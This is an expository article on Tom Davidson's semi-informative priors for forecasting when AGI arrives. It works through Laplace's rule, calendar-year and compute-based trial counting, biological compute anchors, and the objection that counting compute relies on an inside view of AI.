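# The Objection That Compute-Based AGI Priors Rest on an Inside View

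## Estimating when AGI arrives by counting past attempts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical software that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Forecasters often estimate when it will arrive by asking what it would take to build and when researchers will have what they need. Another approach sets the technology aside and asks how long people have usually needed to reach comparably ambitious goals, and how far the lack of success to date should lower expectations. Tom Davidson worked out this approach in detail in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

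Davidson treated AI research as a series of trials, each of which could have produced AGI but didn't, and used the number of failures to estimate the chance of success in later years. The result depends a good deal on what counts as a trial. His central estimate for AGI by the end of 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years and 15% when he counted growth in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into developing an AI system. Critics object that counting compute assumes a theory of AI, namely that computation produces intelligence, when Davidson had set out to forecast without one. Both figures date from 2021 and are included here to illustrate his method. Even then, he cautioned that they left out much of the evidence.

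### Outside and inside views

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. About a year in, he asked the members to write down how long they would need to finish a draft, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked one of them, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. As Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Fox estimated that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all of this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as hopeful as everyone else's. The team took eight more years to finish the book.

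The team's first estimates were an inside view, a forecast based on a specific account of how the work would be done. The members knew how many chapters they planned and how long the first two had taken, and they extrapolated. Fox's figures gave an outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases, without a theory of how this case will unfold. Kahneman grants that the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome was a fluke and proves nothing. His argument for the outside view is general, and he had made it much earlier with Amos Tversky. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, pointed out that a project finishes on time only if nothing goes wrong. Each possible mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people who reason from the plan tend to miss this. The time such projects usually take already reflects these mishaps, so people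 who forecast from it don't have to name any of them. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, likewise traced overly optimistic forecasts to an inside view that "anchors predictions on plans and scenarios".

The economist Robin Hanson applied the distinction to technology. In a 2005 mailing-list post, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process that would produce an innovation and neglect how long similar innovations have taken. He also reproduced a passage in which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers list extrapolating trends, along with constructing scenarios, among the inside methods. This matters for any forecast that relies on the growth of computing power. Usage has since loosened. The entry *inside outside view* on LessWrong, a forum where people often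 discuss such forecasts, notes that "outside view" may now cover more than a comparison with similar past cases.

It is hard to take an outside view of AGI because there are no earlier inventions of it to list, whereas Fox could think of quite a few curriculum teams. Kahneman and Tversky gave predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia would be found as an example of a problem with little or no record of similar cases, and AGI looks much more like that than like the textbook. They offered a partial remedy, which was to compare a different quantity, so that a case that seems unique can become one of many. Development projects in different technologies may have very different costs, but one can still compare the percentages by which they overran their budgets. Davidson's method relies on a similar move when it describes very different research efforts by a single number, the chance of success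 per year.

Davidson wanted a prior, meaning a probability one holds before taking certain evidence into account. A prior is different from an outside view. As Kahneman and Tversky noted, information about similar cases is distinctive because of its kind, whereas a probability is a prior because of when it comes in the order of information. A prior can therefore rely heavily on theory. Davidson wanted his to draw only on the outside view, and the summary Open Philanthropy published with the report presents the result as a starting point that inside-view evidence can then raise or lower.

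### Laplace's rule of succession

To estimate a probability from failures alone, Davidson began with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a problem about the sunrise. Suppose someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the N days so far, and wants to know how likely it is to rise tomorrow. Three sunrises in a row hardly justify certainty about a fourth, so the fraction of past days with a sunrise, which is 100%, is a poor estimate. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance p of rising each day, treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset, and updated those probabilities after each day. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as though the observer had seen two extra days before the first real one, one with a sunrise and one without.

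The record for AGI contains only failures, and under the rule each one lowers the estimated chance of success. The field of AI is usually dated to a 1956 gathering at Dartmouth. By the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without AGI, which puts the chance of success in 2021 at 1/66. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. Multiplying the chances of failure for the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 gives 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or 65/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

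Davidson rejects this figure because Laplace's rule gives a 1/2 chance of success before any trial has taken place. Applied to AI, that means an observer in 1956 should have given AGI even odds of arriving within the first year of work and a 91% chance of arriving within the first ten. Those odds are implausibly high for ambitious research, and they inflate the later estimates too. Lowering the starting chance to something sensible also lowers the figure for 2036. The report's summary gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. Laplace's rule suggests that it will stand for roughly another month, which is silly because we know how long buildings usually last. The rule is suitable only when the time elapsed is our main evidence about what will happen.

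Another defect is that the estimate from Laplace's rule depends on the length of a trial, which ought not to affect when AGI arrives. The rule gives an 83% chance of AGI in the first decade if each trial lasts two years instead of one, and 99% if each lasts a month.

### The four inputs and the update formula

Davidson's repair keeps Laplace's machinery and opens up the choices hidden in it. A complete set of choices is a rule, and each rule has four inputs:

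- The unit is what one counts trials in. Davidson considers calendar years, researcher-years and compute.
- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failure. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes sets how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate.
- The start date is the point from which one counts trials, usually 1956. Failures before it carry no weight.

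Write the first-trial probability as 1/G, and let n be the number of failures so far. With 1 virtual success, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(G + n).

Laplace's rule is the special case G = 2. One can think of G as a number of imaginary observations made before the start, exactly one of them a success. (In technical terms, Davidson replaces Laplace's even spread over p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With 1 virtual success its two parameters are 1 and G − 1, and each failure adds one to the latter.)

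With v virtual successes the formula becomes 1/(G + n/v), so a larger v makes the estimate fall more slowly as failures accumulate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives an example in which the estimate starts at 1/100 and 100 failures follow. With 1 virtual success the estimate halves to 1/200, while with 10 it falls only to 1/110. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and finds that the choice within that range makes little difference. With 1 virtual success, G is also easy to interpret, because the chance of success within the first G − 1 trials is exactly 50%.

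Forecasts usually concern a stretch of years, so one needs the chance of at least one success in the next m trials. The next trial fails with probability 1 − 1/(G + n), which is (G + n − 1)/(G + n). If it does fail, n has gone up by one, and the trial after that fails with probability (G + n)/(G + n + 1). In the product of m such fractions each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, and what remains is (G − 1 + n)/(G − 1 + n + m). Subtracting from 1 gives the chance of success within m further trials:

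m/(G − 1 + n + m).

The formula's denominator adds the imaginary failures (G − 1), the actual failures (n) and the trials still to come (m). The chance of success is m divided by that total.

To avoid the slicing problem, Davidson suggests setting the first-trial probability from a judgment about a whole period, for example a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years of work. That requires G − 1 = 180 for yearly trials and G − 1 = 2,160 for monthly trials. Every term in the fraction is twelve times larger with monthly trials, so the fraction is unchanged, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.2% either way. This method works when the same quantity is divided into smaller pieces, but not when one quantity is replaced by another, such as years by compute, because the share of trials lying ahead can then change.

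### Where 1/300 comes from

The estimate depends mostly on the first-trial probability. Davidson had ruled out using theories of AI to set it, so he looked at reference classes, which are sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect, and asked what chance per year each would suggest.

He puts most weight on ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists eleven historical examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he lowers the probability it suggests, and his cautious estimate is a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort. Solving 100/(G − 1 + 100) = 25% gives a G of about 300, or a first-year probability of about 1/300. His optimistic estimate, a 50% chance within 50 years, gives a first-year probability of about 1/50, and he thinks anything below 1/3000 would be hard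 to defend.

Davidson uses the other reference classes mostly to set upper limits on the yearly chance of AGI. He counts only two cases of technology transforming work and society, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and after allowing for the faster pace of modern progress he caps the yearly chance at about 1/130. He also checks that the method would not predict implausibly many breakthroughs among the other ambitious technologies scientists are now pursuing, which suggests a cap of 1/100 or lower. The research group AI Impacts had found that a notable unsolved conjecture in mathematics has roughly a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year, though Davidson doubts that AGI is much like a conjecture.

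He combined all this by judgment into a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He calls every one of the arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. That seems right, because 1/300 is a considered guess about how hard ambitious research goals tend to be, not a measured frequency. But it uses no information about how AI works, so someone who had never heard of a neural network could have produced it from a decent history of technology.

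### The calendar-year result

Everything is now in place for Davidson's basic case: a first-trial probability of 1/300, a start in 1956, 64 failures by the end of 2020, and 16 further years to the end of 2036. He chose 2036 for comparison with Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, who in 2016 had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%. The formula gives

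16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%.

The same sum with other first-trial probabilities shows how much hangs on that one input.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 50 years of effort | Chance in 2021, after 64 failures | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 51% | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 1/364 | 4.2% |
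| 1/1000 | 4.8% | 1/1064 | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 1.6% | 1/3064 | 0.5% |

Sixty-four years of failure lower the forecast only slightly. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, an observer who ignored the failures would put the chance of AGI in a sixteen-year stretch at 16/315, or 5.1%; counting them lowers it to 4.2%. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from its absence after six decades. Davidson concludes that a very low forecast requires either a belief, held before the work began, that AGI would be extremely hard, or evidence that his method leaves out, because the record of failure alone cannot justify it.

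Past failures do cap the forecast. However easy one thinks AGI is, G cannot fall below 1, so with yearly trials from 1956 the chance of AGI by 2036 cannot exceed 16/80, or 20%. Laplace's rule gives a figure just under that. A later start date raises the cap because there are fewer failures to count. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast from 9% to 12%, but with 1/300 it adds only about half a percentage point.

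The simple formula assumes that research consists of independent trials with a fixed chance of success. But AGI presumably requires several steps in sequence, and the chance of finishing in the first year was surely close to zero. Davidson agrees that the assumption is false but argues that it does little harm. He built models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the chance of success per trial starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simple formula's. The results are close because the stepwise models don't specify how many steps remain, so there might be only one left. He tried only a few such models and says the argument is not conclusive. Still, a factor of two is small next to the spread in the table, where the defensible first-trial probabilities alone move the answer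 from 1.5% to 8.9%.

### The forecaster in isolation

Davidson calls a forecast of this kind a semi-informative prior. It uses only reference classes, common sense, the inputs to AI research and the fact that AGI has not arrived. He illustrates this with a hypothetical person who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and who receives one message a year. Each message lists the past year's inputs to AI research and whether anyone has built AGI. It contains nothing about chess programs, systems that translate or write, or what researchers think they are close to. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by some later year.

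The experiment helps keep theory out, because a person who has no idea what AI systems can do cannot judge how far they are from AGI. In the calendar-year case, each message would contain only the date and the words "no AGI yet". The person could count 64 failures, consult a history of ambitious research projects, and arrive at about 4%.

Davidson's yearly messages also report inputs to AI development, such as researcher-years and compute. Both had been growing quickly, so counting trials in either one puts many more of them in the years just ahead. But isolation alone gives no reason to choose those two inputs rather than research budgets or the number of published papers. Somebody has to choose the inputs before knowing anything about how AI turned out.

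## How compute becomes the unit, and what each step assumes

Counting trials in compute takes more steps than counting them in years. The full report, hosted by Coefficient Giving, starts from others' claim that growth in the compute used to train AI systems is a key driver of progress. Davidson doesn't argue for this claim. He adds it to what the isolated forecaster knows and works out what probability would follow.

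He measures compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions and multiplications. Amounts of compute vary so widely that they are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. His reference point is OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which in September 2020 held the record for development compute, at around 3 × 10^23 FLOP and a cost of about $4.6 million.

### Why only record-breaking systems count

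A compute trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop a single AI system. If the record is 100 units, a system that uses 101 adds one trial and a system that uses 200 adds about 70. A system that uses 99 adds none.

Davidson would ideally have counted 1% increases in the total compute used for AI research to date. He used the record for a single system instead because the total is harder to measure and forecast, and he thought the record might be a reasonable proxy. The two counts match as long as the total stays proportional to the record. But if researchers spent a year running thousands of experiments, none larger than the existing record, the count for that year would be zero. Davidson acknowledges that using the record means embracing a specific hypothesis, that raising the maximum compute used on individual systems drives progress towards AGI.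 Epoch AI's explainer also lists this as an implicit assumption of compute trials.

In an earlier draft he tried another unit, a 1% fall in the price of compute. According to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy copy of the report, he dropped it because it ignored developers' increasing spending on compute.

Counting in percentages also requires a starting amount, since any percentage increase from zero is infinite. Davidson starts from the compute that $1 would have bought in 1956 and assumes that this was not enough to produce AGI. The choice of $1 is arbitrary, but he reports that starting from $10 or $100 would raise the forecast for 2036 by only about one or two percentage points.

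### From compute to progress

To justify giving every 1% increase the same chance of success, Davidson borrows a model of research from the economist Charles Jones. For an ordinary field the model is

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ.

Here A is the field's level of technology, L is the number of researchers at a given time, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present work. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and a negative φ means that ideas get harder to find. For the compute unit, Davidson replaces the number of researchers with the rate at which the record amount of compute, C, is rising:

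dA/dt = δ · (dC/dt) · A^φ.

The number of researchers no longer appears in the equation. If nobody developed a larger system, dC/dt and progress would both be zero, however many people were working on the problem.

The equation can be solved in two steps. Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives

A^(1 − φ) / (1 − φ) = δC,

if A and C both start from nothing. Solving for A gives

A = k · C^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ) and k is a constant.

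So the level of technology, A, is a power of compute, C. Raising C by 1% multiplies A by 1.01^m, whether C is a million FLOP or 10^23. If φ is 0.5, then m is 2, and each 1% increase in compute raises the level of technology by 2.01%.

This works only if φ is below 1, because otherwise m is undefined or negative. Jones had good reason to restrict φ this way, because at φ = 1 the growth rate of technology would be δL and should have risen with the number of researchers. Instead, technology grew at a roughly constant rate in the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. But that evidence is about human researchers across fields. Davidson extends the restriction to compute by analogy and offers no separate evidence that AI responds to compute as technology has responded to researchers.

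Davidson then assumes that each 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of leading to AGI. Since each 1% increase in compute raises A by a fixed percentage, it also has a constant chance of leading to AGI, as the method for counting trials requires. He says the assumption is not trivial. One could instead assume that equal absolute increases in A have equal chances, which would make each successive 1% increase more likely to produce AGI than the last. He finds this unappealing because impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each further 1% of progress.

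All of this is hard to test because nobody has a scale for measuring the level of AI technology. The forecast doesn't need one, because Davidson sets the chance of success per trial separately. The values of δ, k and m therefore never enter the calculation, and the model is used only to justify counting compute in percentages.

### The logarithmic scale

Counting in percentages is the same as measuring on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling has equal weight. Doubling the record takes about 70 increases of 1%, and multiplying it by ten takes about 231. Growth from 10^6 to 10^7 FLOP, a trivial amount of calculation by modern standards, therefore counts as much as growth from 10^23 to 10^24.

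Davidson uses this scale mainly because he doesn't know how much effort AGI requires, even to within a few orders of magnitude. If he counted absolute amounts instead, nearly all the probability would fall within one or two orders of magnitude of effort, which would span about 20 years with effort growing exponentially. He had no grounds for such a precise expectation.

Suppose each FLOP were a trial, and the largest system of 2036 used about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure implied by the more cautious of Davidson's two forecasts. A forecaster who had started with even odds of AGI at 10^24 FLOP would then put the chance of AGI by 2036 above 99%, while one who had started with even odds at 10^30 would put it below 0.1%. Very few starting points would lead to anything in between.

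The logarithmic scale avoids this by allowing for a very wide range of values. It suits someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude, but it treats 10^10 FLOP and 10^30 FLOP as the same kind of possibility, which someone who knew something about brains or computers might not accept.

### Borrowing the first-trial probability

The calendar-year prior, a chance of about 1/300 per year, was based on a record of ambitious research projects. No comparable record exists of how much compute ambitious goals have required, so Davidson converts the yearly figure first into researcher-years and then into compute.

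For researcher-years, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have put in. Davidson reasons that if AI research were growing at a typical pace, changing the unit from calendar years to researcher-years should leave the forecast unchanged. If it were growing unusually fast, the forecast should rise. He takes the typical pace to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014.

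A yearly chance of 1/300 means even odds of success within 299 years. At 4.3% growth, total researcher-years double about every 16.5 years, or about 18 times in 299 years. Davidson's researcher-year prior therefore gives even odds of AGI by the time total researcher-years have grown about 300,000-fold since 1956.

This step assumes that 4.3% is the growth rate of the fields behind the 1/300. Davidson says he would ideally have used the average growth of the research efforts that he used to set that probability, but he used the growth of American research as a whole. That may be too low, according to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy copy, because large, slow-growing fields dominate the total and small fields plausibly grow faster. Davidson also ran the researcher-year numbers at 8.6%, the high end for individual fields, which cut his central estimate for that unit from 8% to 5.1%.

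### The exchange rate between researchers and compute

Converting researcher-years into compute requires an exchange rate, which Davidson calls X. It is the number of doublings of record compute that have the same chance of producing AGI as one doubling of total researcher-years. The higher X is, the less each doubling of compute adds to the chance of AGI, relative to a doubling of researcher-years.

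Davidson estimates X from an OpenAI study of ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. If total researcher-years grew 11% a year, they roughly doubled in that period, so one doubling of research effort had the same effect as about 5.5 doublings of compute. That makes X about 5.5. Davidson uses 5 for his central case and also shows results for 1 and 10.

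One test of image recognition is limited evidence for this estimate, which is also sensitive to the growth rate. Davidson's sources for the growth of AI research range from 3% to 21% a year, and the same 44-fold gain would give an X of about 18 at the low end and about 2.8 at the high end. He thinks 5.5 may be too low, because researchers also contribute in ways that an efficiency measure misses, such as new designs for AI systems. But it could also be too high, because it attributes the whole gain to researchers, who presumably used growing amounts of compute to find the better algorithms.

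X also has to stay fixed as both inputs grow. In the notes to the report, Davidson says he is essentially assuming that technology depends on researcher-years R and compute C through a formula of the form

A = R^α × C^β.

Under this formula, one doubling of R multiplies A by 2^α and X doublings of C multiply it by 2^(βX), so X is α/β. (His footnote gives the ratio as β/α, which doesn't fit his definition.) The formula lets X doublings of compute make up for each halving of the number of researchers, without limit. If the two are less interchangeable than that, X depends on how much of each the field already has, and a single number for it makes no sense, as he acknowledges.

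This formula is in some tension with the growth equation used to define the trial. The equation included compute but not researchers, whereas the estimate of X depends on researchers having achieved a great deal on their own. Davidson's compute forecast uses researchers only to set the starting probability, and their later growth adds nothing. A unit that combined the two inputs would be more consistent, and he lists one, a 1% increase in a mixture of labour and compute, among his ideas for future research.

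He also concedes that the ImageNet estimate is "not strictly allowed" because he had meant to exclude the specifics of AI research, but he defends it as a light anchor.

### One formula for the forecast

All of these steps reduce to a formula that fits on one line. With 1 virtual success, the chance of AGI within the next m trials was m/(G − 1 + n + m), where n counted the failures so far and G − 1 was the number of trials at which the prior gave even odds. Every order of magnitude of compute contains the same number of trials, about 231. Dividing each term by 231 leaves the fraction unchanged and gives

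probability = D/(B + F + D).

- B is the median requirement, the number of orders of magnitude above the 1956 starting point at which the prior gives even odds of AGI.
- F is the number of orders of magnitude that developers have already passed without producing AGI.
- D is the number still to come before the forecast date.

B contains everything assumed in the conversion. It is 299 years, times the orders of magnitude that researcher-years gain per year at 4.3% growth, times X, or

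B = 299 × log10(1.043) × X = 5.47 × X.

For X = 5 this gives 27.3. F comes from history. Davidson assumes that the price of compute fell by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, and spending on the largest system rose from $1 to $4.6 million, which is another 6.7, so F is 17.7. D depends on two forecasts. He expects the price to fall by a further 2 orders of magnitude by 2036, and in his conservative case the largest system of 2036 uses $100 million of compute, which adds 1.34. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then

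3.34/(27.3 + 17.7 + 3.34) = 3.34/48.34, or 6.9%.

Davidson's table lists 7.0%. In his aggressive case, the largest system uses $100 billion of compute. This raises D to 6.34 and the probability to 12.4%, compared with 13% in his table.

Some inputs to the formula affect the forecast more than others. The report gives the historical fall in the price of compute as 11 orders of magnitude in the main text but 13.5 in a footnote. Using 13.5 would lower the conservative forecast only to 6.6%. Doubling the typical growth rate of research to 8.6% would nearly double B and lower the forecast to 4.5%.

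Converting B back into FLOP is a useful check on X. On Davidson's assumptions, one dollar bought about 650,000 FLOP in 1956, so a B of 27.3 puts the even-odds point at about 10^33 FLOP. If X is 1, that point falls to about 10^11 FLOP, which a laptop can now perform in a few seconds. If X is 10, it rises to about 10^60. The probability by 2036 changes much less, from 12.6% to 4.4% in the conservative case, because at the low end F replaces B as the main reason for doubt. This stability is reassuring, but over the range he shows for X, the even-odds point moves from a level developers passed decades ago to one they may never reach.

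D needs forecasts of spending, which depend partly on how AI turns out. Davidson says $100 billion is plausible only if earlier systems show promising and profitable results, so a forecaster who assumes that much spending is already assuming considerable success from those systems.

Compute has grown faster than in the conservative case, in which the largest system of 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. Reaching 10^26 covers about 2.5 of the 3.34 orders of magnitude that Davidson spread over sixteen years. Failing to produce AGI over those 2.5 orders would change the formula's output very little. In 2020 it gave the next order of magnitude a 2.2% chance of producing AGI, and after those failures it would give 2.1%.

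### Setting the median from biology

Davidson also fixes B in a way that bypasses researchers and X, using estimates of how much computation nature needed to produce human intelligence. He grants that this departs somewhat from the spirit of the project, and says he doesn't literally believe any of the hypotheses involved. He includes them because they lead to broadly similar conclusions.

The estimates start from the human brain. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Davidson's, had estimated that it would take about 10^15 FLOP per second to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks. Davidson combined this with three hypotheses:

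- On the lifetime hypothesis, there is a 50% chance of AGI by the time a system's development uses as much compute as a human brain does in its first 30 years. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so the figure is 10^24 FLOP.
- On the evolution hypothesis, there is a 50% chance by the time development uses as much compute as the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors. Ajeya Cotra, another colleague, put this at 10^41 FLOP in a draft report.
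- On the brain-debugging hypothesis, the first AGI will need at least as much computing power as a brain, and its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to fix its faults. Two weeks is about 10^6 seconds, so AGI is impossible below 10^21 FLOP.

Under the debugging hypothesis, no system smaller than 10^21 FLOP could have been AGI, so the failure of such systems provides no evidence and the start date changes. Davidson combines this hypothesis with the evolution hypothesis and starts the count at 10^21 FLOP. The median is 20 orders of magnitude above that, and GPT-3 had covered only about 2.5 of them. He keeps the 1956 start for the lifetime hypothesis, which makes B 18.2 and F 17.7.

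The formula reproduces Davidson's results for both rules and for the rules based on X to within about one percentage point. Each cell on the right shows the formula's answer, then his published figure.

| Rule | B | F | Chance by 2036 if the largest system costs $100 million | Chance by 2036 if it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 5.5 | 17.7 | 12.6% / 13% | 21.5% / 22% |
| X = 5 | 27.3 | 17.7 | 6.9% / 7.0% | 12.4% / 13% |
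| X = 10 | 54.7 | 17.7 | 4.4% / 4.4% | 8.1% / 8.1% |
| Lifetime, start in 1956 | 18.2 | 17.7 | 8.5% / 8.9% | 15.0% / 16% |
| Evolution, start at 10^21 FLOP | 20 | 2.5 | 12.9% / 13% | 22.0% / 22% |

The evolution rule gives a higher probability than the lifetime rule because of the start date, even though it implies that AGI probably needs 10^17 times as much compute. Someone who held the lifetime view in 1956 would have given AGI about even odds of arriving by the time of GPT-3, so AGI's absence would count heavily against that view. Starting the count at 10^21 FLOP discards about 15 of the 17.7 orders of magnitude of compute growth over which AGI did not arrive.

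Davidson doesn't combine the debugging and lifetime hypotheses, mainly because only three orders of magnitude separate them. Assigning a 50% chance of success to such a narrow range would require more confidence than these speculative figures can support, and he found that the combination gave probabilities of 30 to 50%. (The formula gives 38% and 54%.) The lifetime hypothesis also allows for an AGI that runs on much less compute than a brain, which the debugging hypothesis rules out.

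Developers have since trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the lifetime figure, according to Epoch AI. This doesn't refute the lifetime hypothesis, which gave only even odds at 10^24, but it means F now exceeds B under that rule.

### When the compute requirement has a ceiling

The formula has no upper limit on how much compute AGI might need. After the failures up to 2020, the rule with X = 5 gives a 50% chance of AGI only after compute increases by a further 45 orders of magnitude, to around 10^68 FLOP. Anyone who thinks AGI would very probably need no more compute than evolution used has to reject that result.

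Lowering B doesn't solve the problem. Davidson considers a forecaster who is sure that AGI needs at least 10^20 FLOP and 90% confident that it needs no more than 10^40. Because the method's probabilities tail off slowly, it can leave only 10% above 10^40 by putting more than half the probability below 10^23, close to the minimum. He concludes that the method is a poor fit for anyone with a firm upper limit.

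For such a person he suggests spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41. He reserves 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more compute than evolution used, which leaves 4% for each of the 20 orders. By his count GPT-3 had already covered 2.7 of these, and redistributing their share gives each remaining order about 4.5%. The conservative forecast covers 3.3 more orders by 2036 and gives 15%, and the aggressive one covers 6.3 and gives 29% in his table. Each failure raises the chance that the next order of magnitude will succeed under this model, but lowers it under the formula.

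Davidson gets his central figure of 15% for compute by averaging four models: the rule with X = 5, the lifetime rule, the evolution rule and the even spread. He weights the four models equally, and the two spending forecasts equally. Two of the models start counting at 10^21 FLOP, so half the weight depends on the debugging hypothesis. The rule with X = 5 gives about 10% by itself.

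## The objection that counting compute presupposes a theory of intelligence

Davidson's central forecast for 2036 rose from 4% to 15% when he counted compute instead of calendar years. A critic can accept all of his arithmetic and still object that the extra probability comes from a theory of AI, which he had set out to do without. In full, the argument runs:

1. An outside-view prior can draw on the record of similar cases and on the fact that AGI has not arrived. It cannot draw on an account of how anyone would build AGI.
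2. A forecaster who counts trials in compute assumes that AGI can arrive only when somebody develops a system with more compute than any before it, and that each 1% increase in the record has the same chance of producing it.
3. That is an account of how AGI would come about.
4. The record of other ambitious projects does not support this account. People believe it because of what AI researchers have achieved with more compute.
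5. So a prior that counts compute is not an outside-view prior, and whatever it adds to the calendar-year forecast comes from an inside view.

The numbered argument is a reconstruction. Several critics have made parts of it, and Davidson concedes some of it, but apparently nobody has put it in quite this form.

Critics can use this objection to support three claims of increasing strength. The mildest is that compute is not a neutral unit. A more serious claim is that Davidson chose compute with hindsight, after deep learning (training large neural networks on data) had succeeded. The most damaging is that anyone who adopts compute because deep learning succeeded, and then raises the forecast for the same reason, counts the same evidence twice.

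### What the unit commits a forecaster to

Counting trials by calendar year and counting them by compute can give different numbers of trials, and so different probabilities of success, from the same facts. Suppose that in 2021 a developer had raised the compute record tenfold. Someone counting calendar years would have recorded one trial, with a 1/364 chance of success, or 0.27%. Someone counting compute, with Davidson's central exchange rate of 5, would have recorded about 231 trials and put the chance at 2.2%, eight times as high.

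They would also disagree about failure. If researchers had instead spent the ten years from 2021 improving their software without breaking the record, the calendar-year forecaster would have counted ten more failures and lowered their estimate of the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/374. The compute forecaster would not have changed their estimate, because they would have counted no new trials.

Statisticians have noticed a general version of this problem. A Bayesian combines a prior with a likelihood, which is a model of how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis. In *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) point out that people are usually supposed to choose a prior without reference to the likelihood, yet almost all the common techniques for choosing one implicitly rely on a likelihood. Davidson's first-trial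 probability of 1/300 has the same difficulty, because it means nothing until someone defines a trial. That definition also determines how heavily 64 years without AGI should count.

Still, counting trials in compute commits a forecaster to less than the claim that computation produces intelligence. Davidson spreads his uncertainty about the compute AGI needs over dozens of orders of magnitude. With an exchange rate of 10, he reaches even odds of AGI at around 10^60 FLOP, so a forecaster can count trials in compute and think it quite likely that no affordable amount will ever be enough. Counting this way also doesn't imply that larger versions of existing systems would suffice, since new algorithms could accompany each increase.

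Counting compute does rule out AGI without a record-breaking computation. If someone in 2021 had found a much better algorithm and built AGI with a tenth of GPT-3's compute, that would not have counted as a trial. A forecaster with no theory of AI has no reason to exclude this possibility. So premises 2 and 3 hold, but they do little on their own to undermine compute-based priors, because counting years or researchers also involves commitments.

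### The evidence Davidson excluded

Whether compute breaks Davidson's own rules is easier to settle, because he wrote them down. In an appendix, Davidson lists the evidence he takes into account:

- A serious academic field with the explicit aim of building AGI began in 1956.
- Scientific research has produced many impressive technologies over the last few centuries.
- Most relevant experts regard AGI as feasible in principle.
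- AGI would probably have a massive effect on society.
- The years spent, the number of researchers and the amount of compute have followed certain trends, which one can project forward.
- Some probability distributions are unreasonable on their face, such as one that makes AGI ten times as likely in the 2050s as in the 2060s.

He then excludes anything about the methods and achievements of AI research, even the modest argument that AGI won't arrive before 2023 because the best current systems are still some way from it.

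Yet he introduces the compute unit with the claim that compute is a key driver of progress in AI, citing two works about the achievements of AI research. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton looks back over seventy years of AI, including work on chess, Go, speech and vision, and concludes that general methods able to exploit growing computation beat methods that relied on human knowledge of the problem. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, reports that language models' errors fall along a smooth curve as the models, their training data and their compute grow.

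The isolated forecaster could not have read either one. Davidson's list of permitted evidence includes the amount of compute, but the forecaster can't tell whether that amount mattered without knowing what the compute accomplished.

The table sets each kind of evidence that Davidson excludes beside the nearest thing to it in his compute forecast.

| Evidence Davidson excludes | Nearest use in the compute forecast |
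|---|---|
| Methods and achievements of AI research, including extrapolations of progress | Sutton's essay and OpenAI's scaling laws motivate the unit, and an image-recognition study supplies the exchange rate between researchers and compute |
| Estimates of the compute AGI needs | The lifetime and evolution rules put even odds at 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, and the even spread runs from 10^21 to 10^41 |
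| Comparisons between the architecture of AI systems and the brain | The debugging hypothesis says that the first AGI will need at least a brain's computing power, though it makes no claim about architecture |
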